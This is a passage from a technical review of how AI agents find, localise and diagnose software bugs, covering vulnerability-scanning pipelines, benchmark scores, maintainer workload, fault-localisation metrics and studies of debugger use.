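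On the same estimates, maintainers would fix only 21% to 27% of the agents' findings within ten years, so more than two thirds of the real bugs among them would remain. Paina and colleagues think the fixes reflect what maintainers care about, because if maintainers only lacked time, the bugs they left alone would resemble the ones they fixed. I'd be wary of that inference on its own, since maintainers mostly fix bugs they hear about, and users report the ones they notice.

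Even a serious bug can stay in a program for years if nobody notices that it produces wrong results. Paina and colleagues acknowledge that maintainers may be unaware of a bug or lack the capacity to fix it.

### What agents over-report and what they miss

The agents' findings differ in kind from the maintainers' fixes. Paina and colleagues sorted both into 33 types, and these show some of the largest gaps:

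| Type of bug | Share of maintainers' fixes | Share of agents' findings |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic or comparison | 9.9% | 18.5% |
| Unhandled degenerate value | 9.1% | 13.9% |
| Incorrect text-matching pattern (regular expression) | 1.9% | 4.7% |
| Missing branch for a supported kind of input | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| Missing entry in a lookup table | 5.1% | 0.7% |
| Incorrect public type declaration | 4.5% | 1.1% |

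Agents over-report mistakes that are visible in a few lines, such as the unguarded division in `mean`, and under-report missing code. When a branch is missing, no line looks suspicious, so noticing the bug takes some knowledge of what the program should accept. Bugs that show up only in a particular environment also made up a larger share of maintainers' fixes than of agents' reports (10.8% against 4.7%), as did bugs that show up only when somebody looks at the output (3.8% against 0.7%). The agents mostly inspected code, and Paina and colleagues suggest that tools that use software as its users do might find more of the bugs maintainers fix.

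Different models tend to find the same bugs. If GPT-5.6 Luna found a known bug in all nine of its runs, another model had an 87% chance of finding it too, compared with 5% for a bug that Luna never found. Each run also produces rarer findings, and on average only 57% of what Luna reports in one run appears in another. Pooling five runs of Muse Spark 1.3 raised its recall to 26.7%. Keeping only the findings that appeared in all ten Luna runs raised precision to 10.5%.

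There is reason for some caution about the 85%, because the judges came from the same families as the models they judged and may share their blind spots. However, the researchers also graded 180 findings by hand without seeing the panel's verdicts. Both the researchers and the panel could decide 131 of these, and they agreed on 93% of those 131. The share of findings judged valid also varied by model, and was between 64% and 73% for Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Muse Spark.

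The answer key contains errors. When the researchers checked 100 of its bugs by hand, they rejected 12, for reasons such as a description that contradicted the code. A model checking the same 100 rejected 17, but only six of these were among the 12. Because the two checks agreed so little, the researchers had no reliable way to remove the bad entries, so they kept them all. If 12% of the whole list is wrong and no agent matched a wrong entry, the best recall would rise only from 20.8% to about 24%, so the errors don't explain why agents miss most of the bugs.

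### Turning a suspicion into a demonstration

In PROBE, the judges tried to demonstrate a bug only after an agent had reported it. Some deployed systems make the attempt before a person sees the report. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* describes one, codename MDASH, which looks for security flaws with more than 100 specialised agents running on several models. It works in five stages:

1. **Prepare.** The system indexes the code and works out where an attacker could supply input, partly from past commits.
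2. **Scan.** Auditor agents read the code and write down suspected flaws with their evidence.
3. **Validate.** Other agents argue for and against each suspicion, in particular whether any input could reach the flaw.
4. **Remove duplicates.** The system merges reports that describe the same flaw.
5. **Prove.** An agent constructs an input that should trigger the flaw and runs the program on it.

Agents debating a finding are still reasoning from the code, however many there are. The last stage adds dynamic analysis, which runs the program and uses an oracle to check whether it misbehaves. For C and C++, the oracle can be AddressSanitizer, which detects invalid memory accesses as the program runs. An input that triggers the bug is strong evidence because anyone can run it again. But like any crash detector, AddressSanitizer misses bugs that only produce wrong results.

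Microsoft first tried MDASH on a small device driver that it uses in job interviews. The driver contains 21 planted flaws, and Microsoft has never published it, so models are unlikely to have seen it in training. In one run, MDASH found all 21 flaws and raised no false alarms. Microsoft also tested it on old versions of two Windows components. In one, MDASH found 96% of the 28 flaws that Microsoft had confirmed over five years, and in the other it found all seven. These historical tests are easier because Microsoft designed the agents by studying past vulnerabilities and their patches, which may include some of the same flaws.

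New flaws are better evidence. Microsoft's engineers used MDASH to find 16 in the Windows networking and authentication code, and listed them with the May 2026 security updates. Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark* lists ten more from a later month. Microsoft had little reason to accept false reports, because it owns the code and had to write the patches. But it also has a product to promote and chose which results to publish.

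### CyberGym tests reproduction

The best-known score for MDASH comes from CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 past vulnerabilities in open-source projects. Microsoft reported 88.45% in May and 96.5% for a later version. CyberGym gives the agent the vulnerable code and a description of the flaw, and the agent must produce an input that makes the program crash. The scores therefore measure how well MDASH reproduces known flaws, not what share of unknown flaws it would find.

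An AI's ability to find a bug depends a good deal on the description it is given. Of the cases where the first version of MDASH failed because it looked in the wrong part of the code, 82% had a vague description that named no function or file. In blind discovery, the AI gets no description.

The two scores may not be directly comparable either. According to *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, CyberGym counts a crash only if the patched program survives the same input, which helps show that the agent triggered the intended flaw. Microsoft's 96.5% includes any crash, even one caused by a different flaw. Epoch AI considers the benchmark essentially saturated, since leading models now produce some crash in at least 95% of cases.

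Of the 52 cases that the later version missed, Microsoft traced eight to the scan and ten to the validating agents, which had dismissed a real flaw as a false alarm. In one of those ten, the scanning agent correctly suspected that the program used memory after releasing it, but reported only that there was a risk if some cleanup code released the memory. The validating agents found no code path that did so and rejected the report. When Microsoft repeated the case with GPT-5.5, the model identified the line responsible, which gave the validators a specific line to check.

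The other 34 misses came at the last stage, where the system failed to create an input that triggered the bug. Some programs accept only complex file formats, such as fonts or video, and some were too slow or complicated to build. Failing to trigger a suspected bug is therefore weak evidence that it isn't real, and a system that reports only the bugs it can demonstrate will discard some real ones.

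A newer benchmark, CyberGym-E2E, also covers detection and patching. TrustList's *MAI Cyber 2 Flash* (2026), a product listing, relays Microsoft's claim that its specialist security model completed 92.3% of 813 tasks on this benchmark. Microsoft excluded another 92 tasks because they overlapped with the model's training data. CyberGym-E2E is closer to testing discovery than CyberGym is, but it still uses known flaws.

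### Finding flaws and exploiting them

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release because of its hacking ability. In this programme, called Project Glasswing, about 50 partners used the model to search their own software for bugs, while Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects.

In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and distinguished finding a vulnerability from exploiting it, two abilities that announcements often combine. Exploiting a vulnerability means using it to do something useful to an attacker, which usually takes more than causing a crash. Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months) across about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploitation.

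Epoch AI had no comparable benchmark for finding flaws, so it looked at what organisations reported. The number of serious vulnerabilities published by 21 large organisations was 142% above their 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI attributes part of the rise to easier discovery, but spending rose at the same time, because Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model. An organisation that searches ten times as hard will find more flaws even with an old model.

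The partners' most striking figures have the same problem. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that Palo Alto Networks, a security company, found 75 bugs with models from Anthropic and OpenAI, compared with its usual 5 to 10 a month. The Firefox fixes leave little doubt that Mythos Preview finds many real flaws, but measuring how much better it is than its predecessors would require running them all on the same code with the same budget.

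Earlier systems already showed signs of being good at this. The startup AISLE reported that small open models recognised several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a known flaw is easier than finding it among thousands of files. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* describes how Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, used the company's coding agent to find several serious flaws in the Linux kernel, of a kind he had never found before.

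IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* cites assessments that Mythos Preview advanced most in discovering flaws, but the security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, rejects the claim that it finds more than other models. Epoch AI thinks the gain in finding flaws probably lies mostly in fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter. Finding flaws and exploiting them are connected, since a model that can exploit a suspected flaw can also show that it is real.

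### How many of the reports hold up

By late May, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical in severity. Independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) valid and agreed with the severity rating for 1,094 (62.4%). This is good evidence that most of the high and critical reports are real, but it doesn't cover the roughly 17,000 findings that the model rated lower.

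Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck compared these claims with Anthropic's public ledger about five months into the project. As Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, reports, the total had reached 26,153 findings, of which 2,736 appeared in the ledger:

| Status in the ledger | Findings |
|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers, no confirmed fix | 2,096 |
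| Withdrawn | 245 |
| Fixed | 202 |
| Not yet reported to maintainers | 191 |
| Duplicate | 2 |

Garrity notes that more reports have been withdrawn than fixed, and doubts Anthropic's figure for the share of findings that are valid, which was 91.4% by then. The comparison is less damaging than it looks, because withdrawals will tend to come before fixes, which take more work. Withdrawals make up 9% of the ledger, but most of the other entries are still open and could end up either withdrawn or fixed. Severity is a clearer problem. Among the findings in the ledger that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Garrity also found that the ledger listed 202 fixes, while Anthropic claimed 421 on its dashboard.

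The precision of an AI bug search depends on whether only vulnerabilities count as valid findings or other bugs do too. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners when Mythos Preview produced five findings. One was a low-severity vulnerability. Epoch AI describes the other four as false positives, while Garrity counts three false positives and one genuine bug with no security consequences. Precision is therefore 20% for vulnerabilities and, by Garrity's count, 40% for all bugs. Curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that the model found more than earlier tools had. But with so few flaws left to find, curl is a poor test of how the model compares with those tools on less thoroughly checked code.

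### The maintainers' time

Even a valid report takes time to handle, and volunteers maintain many open-source projects. Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation, told Axios (*AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, 2026) that a popular project used to get two or three bug reports a week. Some now get hundreds at once. Many submitters can't answer follow-up questions, which suggests that an AI tool found the problem and perhaps wrote the report too.

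A maintainer of the image-processing program ImageMagick said it takes 30 minutes to an hour to read and understand one security report. At that rate, a hundred reports take 50 to 100 hours before anyone starts on a fix. Anthropic says that a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers have asked the company to send reports more slowly.

The backlog has still grown. By 22 May, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 vulnerabilities and knew of patches for 97, according to its dashboard as quoted in a message on the Openwall mailing list (2026). By 2 November, it had disclosed 5,087 and knew of patches for 629, according to Anthropic (2026). The share with a known patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled to about 4,500. Some of those may have been fixed without an announcement. The security firm Trail of Bits, which often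 sends a proposed fix with its reports, lists 2,036 potential bugs across 70 codebases. The projects have accepted fixes for 466 of them, or 23%.

GitHub and its parent company Microsoft tried to take some of this work off maintainers in a pilot that used MDASH. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes how the pilot reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects. According to 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Chinese-language news report, a Microsoft model did the initial scan and GitHub's security researchers removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed each remaining problem by hand and worked out a solution before contacting the maintainers. The checking took about two days per project.

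We can't tell from the drop from thousands to 99 how many of the raw findings were false, because some were duplicates. By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99, and 14 of those fixes had reached users in a released version. These counts don't show whether the fixes removed the causes of the bugs. A maintainer of Netty, a networking library in the pilot, told GitHub that the bottleneck was no longer finding vulnerabilities but fixing them, which depended on how much time the maintainers had.

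## Can AI find the code that caused a known failure?

When a program crashes or fails a test, programmers know it has a bug but still have to find it. They had tools for this long before language models, and the best-known one illustrates why locating bugs is hard.

### Counting which tests run each line

Spectrum-based fault localisation ranks code by how often failing and passing tests run it. A tool runs the test suite, records which lines each test executes, and gives the highest scores to lines that run mostly in failing tests. One popular formula, Ochiai, comes from molecular biology. *Studying the Impact of Early Test Termination Due to Assertion Failure* (2025) gives the score of a line as

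score = ef / √((ef + nf)(ef + ep))

where ef is the number of failing tests that run the line, nf the number of failing tests that do not, and ep the number of passing tests that run it. This is the geometric mean of two shares: the share of failing tests that run the line, ef / (ef + nf), and the share of failures among the tests that run it, ef / (ef + ep). Suppose two tests fail and three pass:

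| Tests that run the line | ef | nf | ep | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both failing tests and one passing test | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.82 |
| One failing test alone | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 |
| All five tests | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0.63 |

The line in the second row loses points because it didn't run in one of the failures, and the line in the third row loses points because it also runs whenever the program works.

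A high score shows only that running a line correlates with test failure. Code that logs an error message may run only after something has gone wrong, so it can get a perfect score of 1 without being at fault. A faulty line can also score no higher than its neighbours. In the score-averaging program, every line runs in every test. If the failing tests use the files (4) and (4, 8), and the passing tests use (6, 6), (5, 5) and (7, 7, 7), then every line scores 0.63, including the faulty one with `rows[1:]`.

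Real test suites often give the formula even less information. In *How do Execution Features Improve Statistical Fault Localization?*, Smytzek and Zeller (2026) applied Ochiai and four similar formulas to 310 real Python bugs. A line changed by the developers' fix ranked first for only 15.3% of them. In 72% of cases, only one test failed. Every line that this test runs has ef = 1 and nf = 0, so its Ochiai score is 1 / √(1 + ep), which depends only on how many passing tests run the line.

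Smytzek and Zeller tried adding richer information about each run, such as the values of variables. Accuracy rose only to 16.1% when they learned how to weigh this information from the failing program's own tests, but reached 29.0% when they learned it from bugs in other projects. Learning from other bugs evidently helps, and language models' training data includes a great many of them.

### What a model has to go on

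A model can also use evidence that test counts leave out. Most studies start from an issue report, a written description of the problem. *What File-Level Hits Hide in Bug Localization* (Chen, Lao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which somebody reports that login fails after a token refresh, which makes `auth/login.py` an obvious candidate.

A crash usually comes with a stack trace, which lists the functions that were active when the program stopped. The repair system in *kAgent* (2025) relies on the faulty file appearing somewhere in the crash report. The file did appear there for 207 of 236 Linux kernel crashes that developers had fixed by changing a single file.

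To locate a fault, an agent can search the project for words from the bug report, open files and follow calls from one function to the next. In *SHERLOC*, Tamoyan, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) found that repair agents use half their budget on locating faults before they edit anything. When the researchers gave such agents the locations and findings from a separate localisation system, the share of issues resolved rose by about six percentage points on average.

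Tests remain useful for narrowing the search or checking an answer. In *SemLoc* (2026), a model writes conditions that should hold at particular points in the program, and the system checks them while the tests run. On 809 real bugs, its first answers were about as accurate as those of a model that received the same inputs and answered directly. The advantage was that the tests confirmed two thirds of SemLoc's answers, and 93.6% of the confirmed ones were right. *Towards Better Linux Kernel Fault Localization* (2026) describes a system that compares failing tests with slightly altered versions that pass. This is close to Zeller's idea that a cause is the smallest difference between a run that fails and one that doesn't.

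### File, function and line

Researchers usually report Top-N accuracy, the share of failures for which a correct location is among the tool's first N suggestions. Suppose a tool ranks the right file first for one bug, second for another and sixth for a third, but doesn't list it for a fourth. Across these four bugs, its Top-1 accuracy is 25%, its Top-3 accuracy is 50% and its Top-10 accuracy is 75%. "Hit@1" and "accuracy@1" generally mean the same as Top-1.

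Researchers normally treat the place where developers made their fix as the correct location. This is convenient, but Smytzek and Zeller point out that a program's state may first go wrong somewhere other than the code a fix has to change.

Finding the right file is much easier than finding the right function or line, and current models are very good at it in ordinary Python projects. Many studies use SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues from 12 such projects, in either a 300-issue version (Lite) or a 500-issue version checked by people (Verified). *RGFL* (Sepidband, Taherkhani and colleagues, 2026) raised Top-1 accuracy for files, the share of issues where the first choice is right, from 71.4% to 85% on Verified. In the study by Chen and colleagues, GPT-6.1 Sol, which could search and read the code, chose the right file first for 188 of 193 issues from Lite (97%).

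A file can hold dozens of functions, though. Chen and colleagues also tested small models that rank files and then functions. When these models put the right file first, they put a correct function first only 45.0% of the time. In more than 90% of the misses, a correct function was among the candidates, but the models saw only the functions' names and a short summary of the file. On the same candidates, replacing an off-the-shelf small model with a stronger one that ranked all the functions together raised accuracy by about 36 percentage points. The 45% therefore comes from one small-model method and is weak evidence of what a strong agent could do.

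A model can identify the faulty function but still pick the wrong lines within it. *BLAgent* (2026) attributes 26.6% of its failures to this error.

Giving a repair tool the wrong function matters more when the tool can edit only that function. Chen and colleagues studied three small models that could rewrite only the function they received. The models produced a passing patch in 60 of 243 attempts when given the right function and in 2 of 484 when given the wrong one. When a model received the whole file, the gap was smaller and statistically uncertain, since the model could find the right function itself.

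### Crashes in the Linux kernel

The Linux kernel is much harder to search because it has more than 50,000 files and crashes often happen far from the fault. In *Taming System Complexity* (2025), the best agent ranked the right file first for 41.6% of real kernel bugs.

*KernelDiag* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did better on a different set of 279 crashes. One agent reads the crash report, another reads the kernel's log, and a third reads the requests to the kernel that triggered the crash. Each agent explores the source code and records what it finds as a graph of causes and effects. Other agents use these graphs to rank files and then functions. The table separates crashes by whether the report, log or requests included the name of the faulty file or function.

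| | File, Top-1 | File, Top-10 | Function, Top-1 | Function, Top-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes | 65.95% | 97.13% | 33.33% | 70.25% |
| Location named | 70.90% | 99.18% | 53.05% | 95.12% |
| Location not named | 31.43% | 82.86% | 5.22% | 34.78% |

The system ranked the right function first about half the time when the function's name appeared in the material it was given, and about 5% of the time when it did not. Two earlier methods never ranked the right function first when the name was missing. Much of what looks like tracing a crash to its cause is therefore choosing from function names already in that material.

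Wang and colleagues give an example from the ext4 file system. The kernel crashed in a function called `ext4_es_cache_extent`, but the fault was in `__ext4_fill_super`, which runs when the kernel mounts a disk and had accepted corrupted data. The crash report included neither the faulty function nor its file. The AI system identified the right function from a log message about a failed checksum during mounting. The developers traced the crash to a status flag that a corrupted disk could set, which made the kernel skip some safety checks. The AI system's explanation was less exact, attributing the crash to poor validation in general without mentioning the flag.

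An explanation can also be clear and wrong. GPT-5.2 graded the system's explanations from 1 to 5. Clarity averaged 4.28 when the system had chosen the right function and 4.18 when it had not, while agreement with the developers' fix fell from 3.65 to 2.48.

These results may understate what is possible now, because the system ran on DeepSeek-V3, a model from December 2024. Memorised fixes don't seem to explain its success, since it did even better on 50 crashes from after the model's release, with Top-1 accuracy of 70% for files and 48% for functions. But those crashes were also easier, because the function it had to find was missing from the material in only 24% of them, compared with 41% of the original set.

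### Rewriting the code without changing what it does

A model that located faults by working out what the code does should still find them after somebody renames a variable or adds a comment. Haroon, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability*, tested this on ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5:

1. They collected 1,307 Python and Java programs of at least 50 lines, each with a description of what it should do.
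2. They planted a fault in a single line, such as a loop that stops one step early or a plus sign in place of a minus.
3. They asked each model for the number of the faulty line, and dropped any task that no model could solve.
4. If a model found the fault, they rewrote the program without changing its behaviour and asked the same model again. They gave variables misleading names, added misleading comments, inserted code that never runs, or changed the order of the functions.

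This produced 750,013 tasks. After the rewrites, the models missed 78% of the faults they had found before. Code that never runs hurt the models' performance more than misleading comments did, and misleading names hurt it least. In one program, which places queens on a chessboard so that none can attack another, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found a loop that stopped too early. After the researchers renamed a function and a variable and added a comment that misdescribed the code, the model identified an unrelated line as the fault. Of the faults the models found, 56% were in the first quarter of the program and only 6% were in the last quarter.

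The 78% probably overstates how much the models relied on surface cues. The researchers rewrote only programs whose fault the model had already found, so they could not count cases where a rewrite helped. Luck may well have played a part in the original results, because most of the models found fewer than half of the faults to begin with. A model that found a fault by luck could miss it on the second attempt even if the rewrite had no effect.

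A later, similar test of newer models had a very different result. Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*, planted 610 single-line faults in short Python solutions to programming puzzles and rewrote the programs in five ways. They used tests to check that each rewritten program still failed in the same way and that undoing the fault still fixed it. The table shows how often each model found the fault by reading the code without running anything.

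| Model | Original programs | Rewritten programs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Qwen 3.8 (27 billion parameters) | 98.8% | 97.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 98.2% | 96.7% |

Replacing variable names with single letters made almost no difference, and neither did adding useless code until the programs were five times as long. The two kinds of rewrite that restructured loops and put double negatives into conditions did the most harm. Even then, Daxerer and colleagues' counts imply that GPT-6 Luna no longer found only about 4% of the faults it had reliably found in the original programs. In about 70% of its new mistakes, it blamed a double negative that looked odd but worked correctly.

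The difference probably comes from the programs tested as well as the models. The faulty programs in this study had a median length of about 13 lines, while those of Haroon and colleagues averaged 250. The puzzles are also public, so a model may recognise one even after a rewrite. The newer study shows that the best models can reason about short, well-described programs whatever the variables are called, but not that they would do equally well on long ones.

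### When the file names disappear

Surface cues also matter in whole projects, where a file's name may reveal its contents. Chen and colleagues trained two versions of a small model to rank files, one with the opening lines of each file and one with only the file names. The second version never read any code, yet it scored 55.7%, almost the same as the first version's 57.0%. When the researchers replaced the names with meaningless labels, the first version fell to 39.7% and the second to 0.3%.

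For systems that could read complete files, the researchers then replaced the names. The table shows how many of the 193 issues each system got right with its first choice.

| System | Original names | Meaningless names |
|---|---|---|
| Search tools with GPT-6.1 Sol | 188 | 188 |
| Moatless with GPT-4o | 143 | 131 |
| Search tools with GPT-4.1-mini | 142 | 92 |
| Agentless with GPT-4o | 135 | 0 |

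Agentless and Moatless, two established localisation systems, ran on the same model here, so the difference between them is how they search. Agentless starts by using folder and file names to narrow down the project, but meaningless names give it no information to use. Moatless relies more on searching the code itself. GPT-6.1 Sol did not need meaningful names to find the relevant code.

In *RepoMirage*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed more than names in the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They routed imports through chains of extra files, renamed the file that needed fixing and surrounded it with near-copies, and moved constants into separate data files. The programs behaved as before, but the average share of issues that eight models resolved fell from 66.8% to 49.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 75.2% to 63.2%. These figures measure repair, so in some of the additional failures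 the model may have found the fault but not fixed it. The changes also made the projects harder for people to follow, since the relevant information was spread over more files. The models were older than GPT-6.1 Sol, which might cope better.

### Finding the file and missing the fault

An agent can open the right file, correctly identify much of the problem and still change the wrong code. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compared 19 agents on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified. There were 55 issues that no agent solved. For 12 of these, the developers' fix changed at most ten lines in one file, and the benchmark's human reviewers had estimated that each would take less than an hour to fix.

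Mehtiyev and Assunção reviewed the best agents' work on these 12 issues. The agents found the right file in all 12 and edited it in 10. In one case, the agent wrote the correct fix and then abandoned it. In another, it lacked specialised knowledge about typesetting formulas. The researchers attribute the other 10 failures to poor "architectural judgement". In these, the agent typically changed code that used a wrong value instead of the code that produced it, or misjudged how far the fix should reach.

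Take, for example, the issue matplotlib-23476, in a Python library for drawing charts. On some high-resolution screens, matplotlib doubles a figure's resolution to make it look sharp and stores the original value separately. But when a program saves the figure to a file in Python's own format, matplotlib saves the doubled value. Loading the figure doubles it again, so the resolution goes from 200 to 400 to 800 with each save and reload. The developers fixed this with three lines in `figure.py` that restore the original value before saving.

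The best agent found `figure.py` and identified that the resolution was doubling. It then tried to prevent the doubling by editing four other files, which control how matplotlib draws on different systems. The patch failed the benchmark's tests.

The doubling is deliberate and necessary for a sharp display. The program's state becomes corrupted only when the doubled value enters the saved file. The agent had not located the fault if that means finding where the state first becomes corrupted, although it would have succeeded if scored on finding the right file. Its mistake is similar to patching code at the site of a crash, because both change the code where the problem is visible.

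Mehtiyev and Assunção chose these 12 issues because every agent failed on them, so the sample can't show how common such mistakes are. The tests may also have been unusually demanding. Fixes for these issues had to make an average of 2.4 failing tests pass, compared with 1.2 for similarly small fixes that every agent got right. The strongest agent in the comparison used Claude Opus 4.5, and later models may solve some of the 12.

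## Does running the program lead to a better diagnosis?

An agent with a shell can repeat the run that failed and watch what happens. The work then resembles what a human programmer does:

1. Reproduce the failure, usually by turning the bug report into a short script or test.
2. Form a hypothesis about the cause.
3. Observe the program's state, either by adding print statements or with a debugger, a tool that pauses the program at a chosen line and shows the values of its variables.
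4. Revise the hypothesis if the values contradict it, and look again.
5. Edit the code.
6. Run the test again, along with the project's other tests.

Each observation can eliminate explanations that reading leaves open.

| Observation | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| The test fails on the unchanged code | That the problem needs conditions missing from the report |
| The program never reaches a suspected line | That this line produced the wrong value |
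| A function receives correct values and returns a wrong one | That the code which computed those values is at fault |
| The failure persists after the agent corrects a suspicious value by hand | That this value alone caused the failure |
| The test still fails after an edit | That the edit is a complete fix |

A passing test after an edit rules out much less, because a symptom patch can pass too.

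A reader could in principle work out most of these values from the code, but this takes a correct calculation at every step and sometimes facts that the code doesn't contain. *debug-gym* (Yuan, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes a small shopping-cart program whose test expected a total of 10.225 to round to 10.23. The installed version of Python rounded it down. Agents running on two weaker models never passed that test. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet typed the rounding expression into the debugger, saw the result and switched to another rounding method.

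A final output often shows that something went wrong without showing where. The astronomy library Astropy has a function that computes a matrix of which model inputs affect which outputs, and for some nested models it returned a wrong matrix without crashing. *Empowering Autonomous Debugging Agents with Efficient Dynamic Analysis* (Xiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reproduced the problem, edited the code, reran its script and got the same wrong matrix. The agent would have learned more from a record of one call to the function `_cstack`. That function received a correct matrix, with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, but one of its lines filled the matching part of the result with 1s instead of copying those values.

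### Writing a test that fails

Bug reports rarely include a failing test, so the agent has to write one. A valid reproduction test fails on the faulty code and passes once the correct fix is applied, and benchmarks such as SWT-Bench score test-writing systems by that standard. A test that fails for the wrong reason keeps failing after the fix.

Better reproduction tests don't necessarily lead to better patches. *SWE-Doctor* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested mini-SWE-agent, a simple open-source agent that writes its own test before editing. Running on GPT-5.4, the agent resolved 74 of 100 issues from SWE-bench Verified. With each of three specialised generators in place of its own test-writing step, it resolved 71, 71 and 73. Even the best generator, which produced valid tests for 70 of the 100 issues, brought no overall gain, though drops of one to three issues are too small to show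 that the generators did harm.

One reason is that a valid test may cover only part of the problem. In the web framework Django, the administration pages displayed Chinese characters in some data fields as codes such as `\u4e2d`. Both the editable form and the read-only page had the fault, but the generated test checked only the form. The agent fixed the form and stopped when the test passed.

SWE-Doctor, the system that came out of this study, uses tests as places to start debugging. It first splits the bug report into separate requirements and writes a test for each one. A second agent then runs each test under a debugger, works backwards from the failure and fills in a diagnosis record with

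- the files and functions that it suspects;
- the symptom, such as an exception or a failed assertion (a statement in a test that some result should hold);
- the path from the line that failed back to the suspected code;
- other code that a change might affect, such as callers of the function;
- a suggested direction for the fix;
- the supporting evidence, including the expressions it evaluated, their values and the branch that the program took.

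SWE-Doctor rejects a diagnosis if the agent has not gathered any evidence from running the program. This stops an agent from naming a plausible location based on the bug report alone. Zeller's standard for a cause is stricter, since it requires changing the supposed cause and seeing the failure disappear. An agent could satisfy SWE-Doctor's rule by running the test once and submitting the theory it already had.

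Finally, mini-SWE-agent receives the requirements and the diagnosis records and writes the patch. Averaged over five models, SWE-Doctor resolved 75.7% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 73.7% for mini-SWE-agent alone. On 107 Python bugs from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, SWE-Doctor resolved 59.4% and mini-SWE-agent alone resolved 50.5%. SWE-Doctor cost $0.64 per issue on that benchmark, compared with $0.52 for mini-SWE-agent alone.

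To measure how much the diagnosis stage contributed, the researchers ran GPT-5.4-mini on 50 of the harder issues without that stage, giving the tests straight to the patching agent.

| Version | All 50 issues | Issues with valid tests | Issues with invalid tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 44% | 53.3% | 40.6% |
| SWE-Doctor without diagnosis | 48% | 60.0% | 40.6% |
| SWE-Doctor | 56% | 60.0% | 53.1% |

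The diagnosis stage added four resolved issues, all among those whose tests were invalid. That makes sense if a test with a wrong expectation is a poor target for a patch but still runs the faulty code, where the debugging agent can inspect it. But four issues is a small number, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the runtime evidence, because removing the stage also removed a round of analysis and a suggested fix. A stricter comparison would keep the stage and have the agent write its diagnosis from the code alone.

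### Debuggers compared with print statements

Studies that add or remove a debugger come closer to isolating the effect of runtime evidence, but their results look contradictory. An early system, ChatDBG, let GPT-4 explain crashes and propose fixes by issuing commands to standard debuggers. Later studies measured whether debugger access raises the share of issues an agent resolves. The figures in the table are comparable only within a row, because Yuan and colleagues used SWE-bench Lite and the other two groups used SWE-bench Verified.

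| Study | Model | No debugger | Debugger | What the agent without a debugger could run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | GPT-4o | 19.1% | 17.2% | The tests |
| Yuan and colleagues | o3-mini | 8.5% | 22.1% | The tests |
| Yuan and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.2% | 48.4% | The tests |
| Xiang and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.0% | 55.8% | Any shell command |
| Magnuson, Kitanidis and Lee (2026), in *Pdb or Not to Be* | Nemotron-3-Ultra | 56.7% | 49.6% | Any shell command |
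| Magnuson and colleagues | GPT-OSS-120B | 56.7% | 40.3% | Any shell command |

The difference in the last column probably explains much of the disagreement. In debug-gym, an agent without the debugger could inspect a variable only by adding a print statement, and each edit used up one of its ten rewrites. The debugger let the stronger models get this information without using up rewrites. An agent with a shell can already write a script to print any value it needs.

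Magnuson and colleagues made the best-controlled comparison. Their two agents had the same model, prompts, budget and editing tools, but one had a shell and the other had Python's debugger and a restricted way to run scripts. In early trials, the debugger agent often edited files without inspecting the program's state. The researchers therefore blocked its edits until it had successfully used the debugger at least once, but it still did worse than the shell agent.

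In a single pair of runs, each agent solved some issues that the other missed, which might suggest that the two tools suit different bugs. But two runs of the same agent also solve different issues. Magnuson and colleagues ran each agent three times and estimated the chance that at least one of two runs succeeds. If the shell agent solves an issue in *b* of its three runs and the debugger agent in *d* of its three, that chance for one run of each is

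1 − (3 − *b*)(3 − *d*) / 9.

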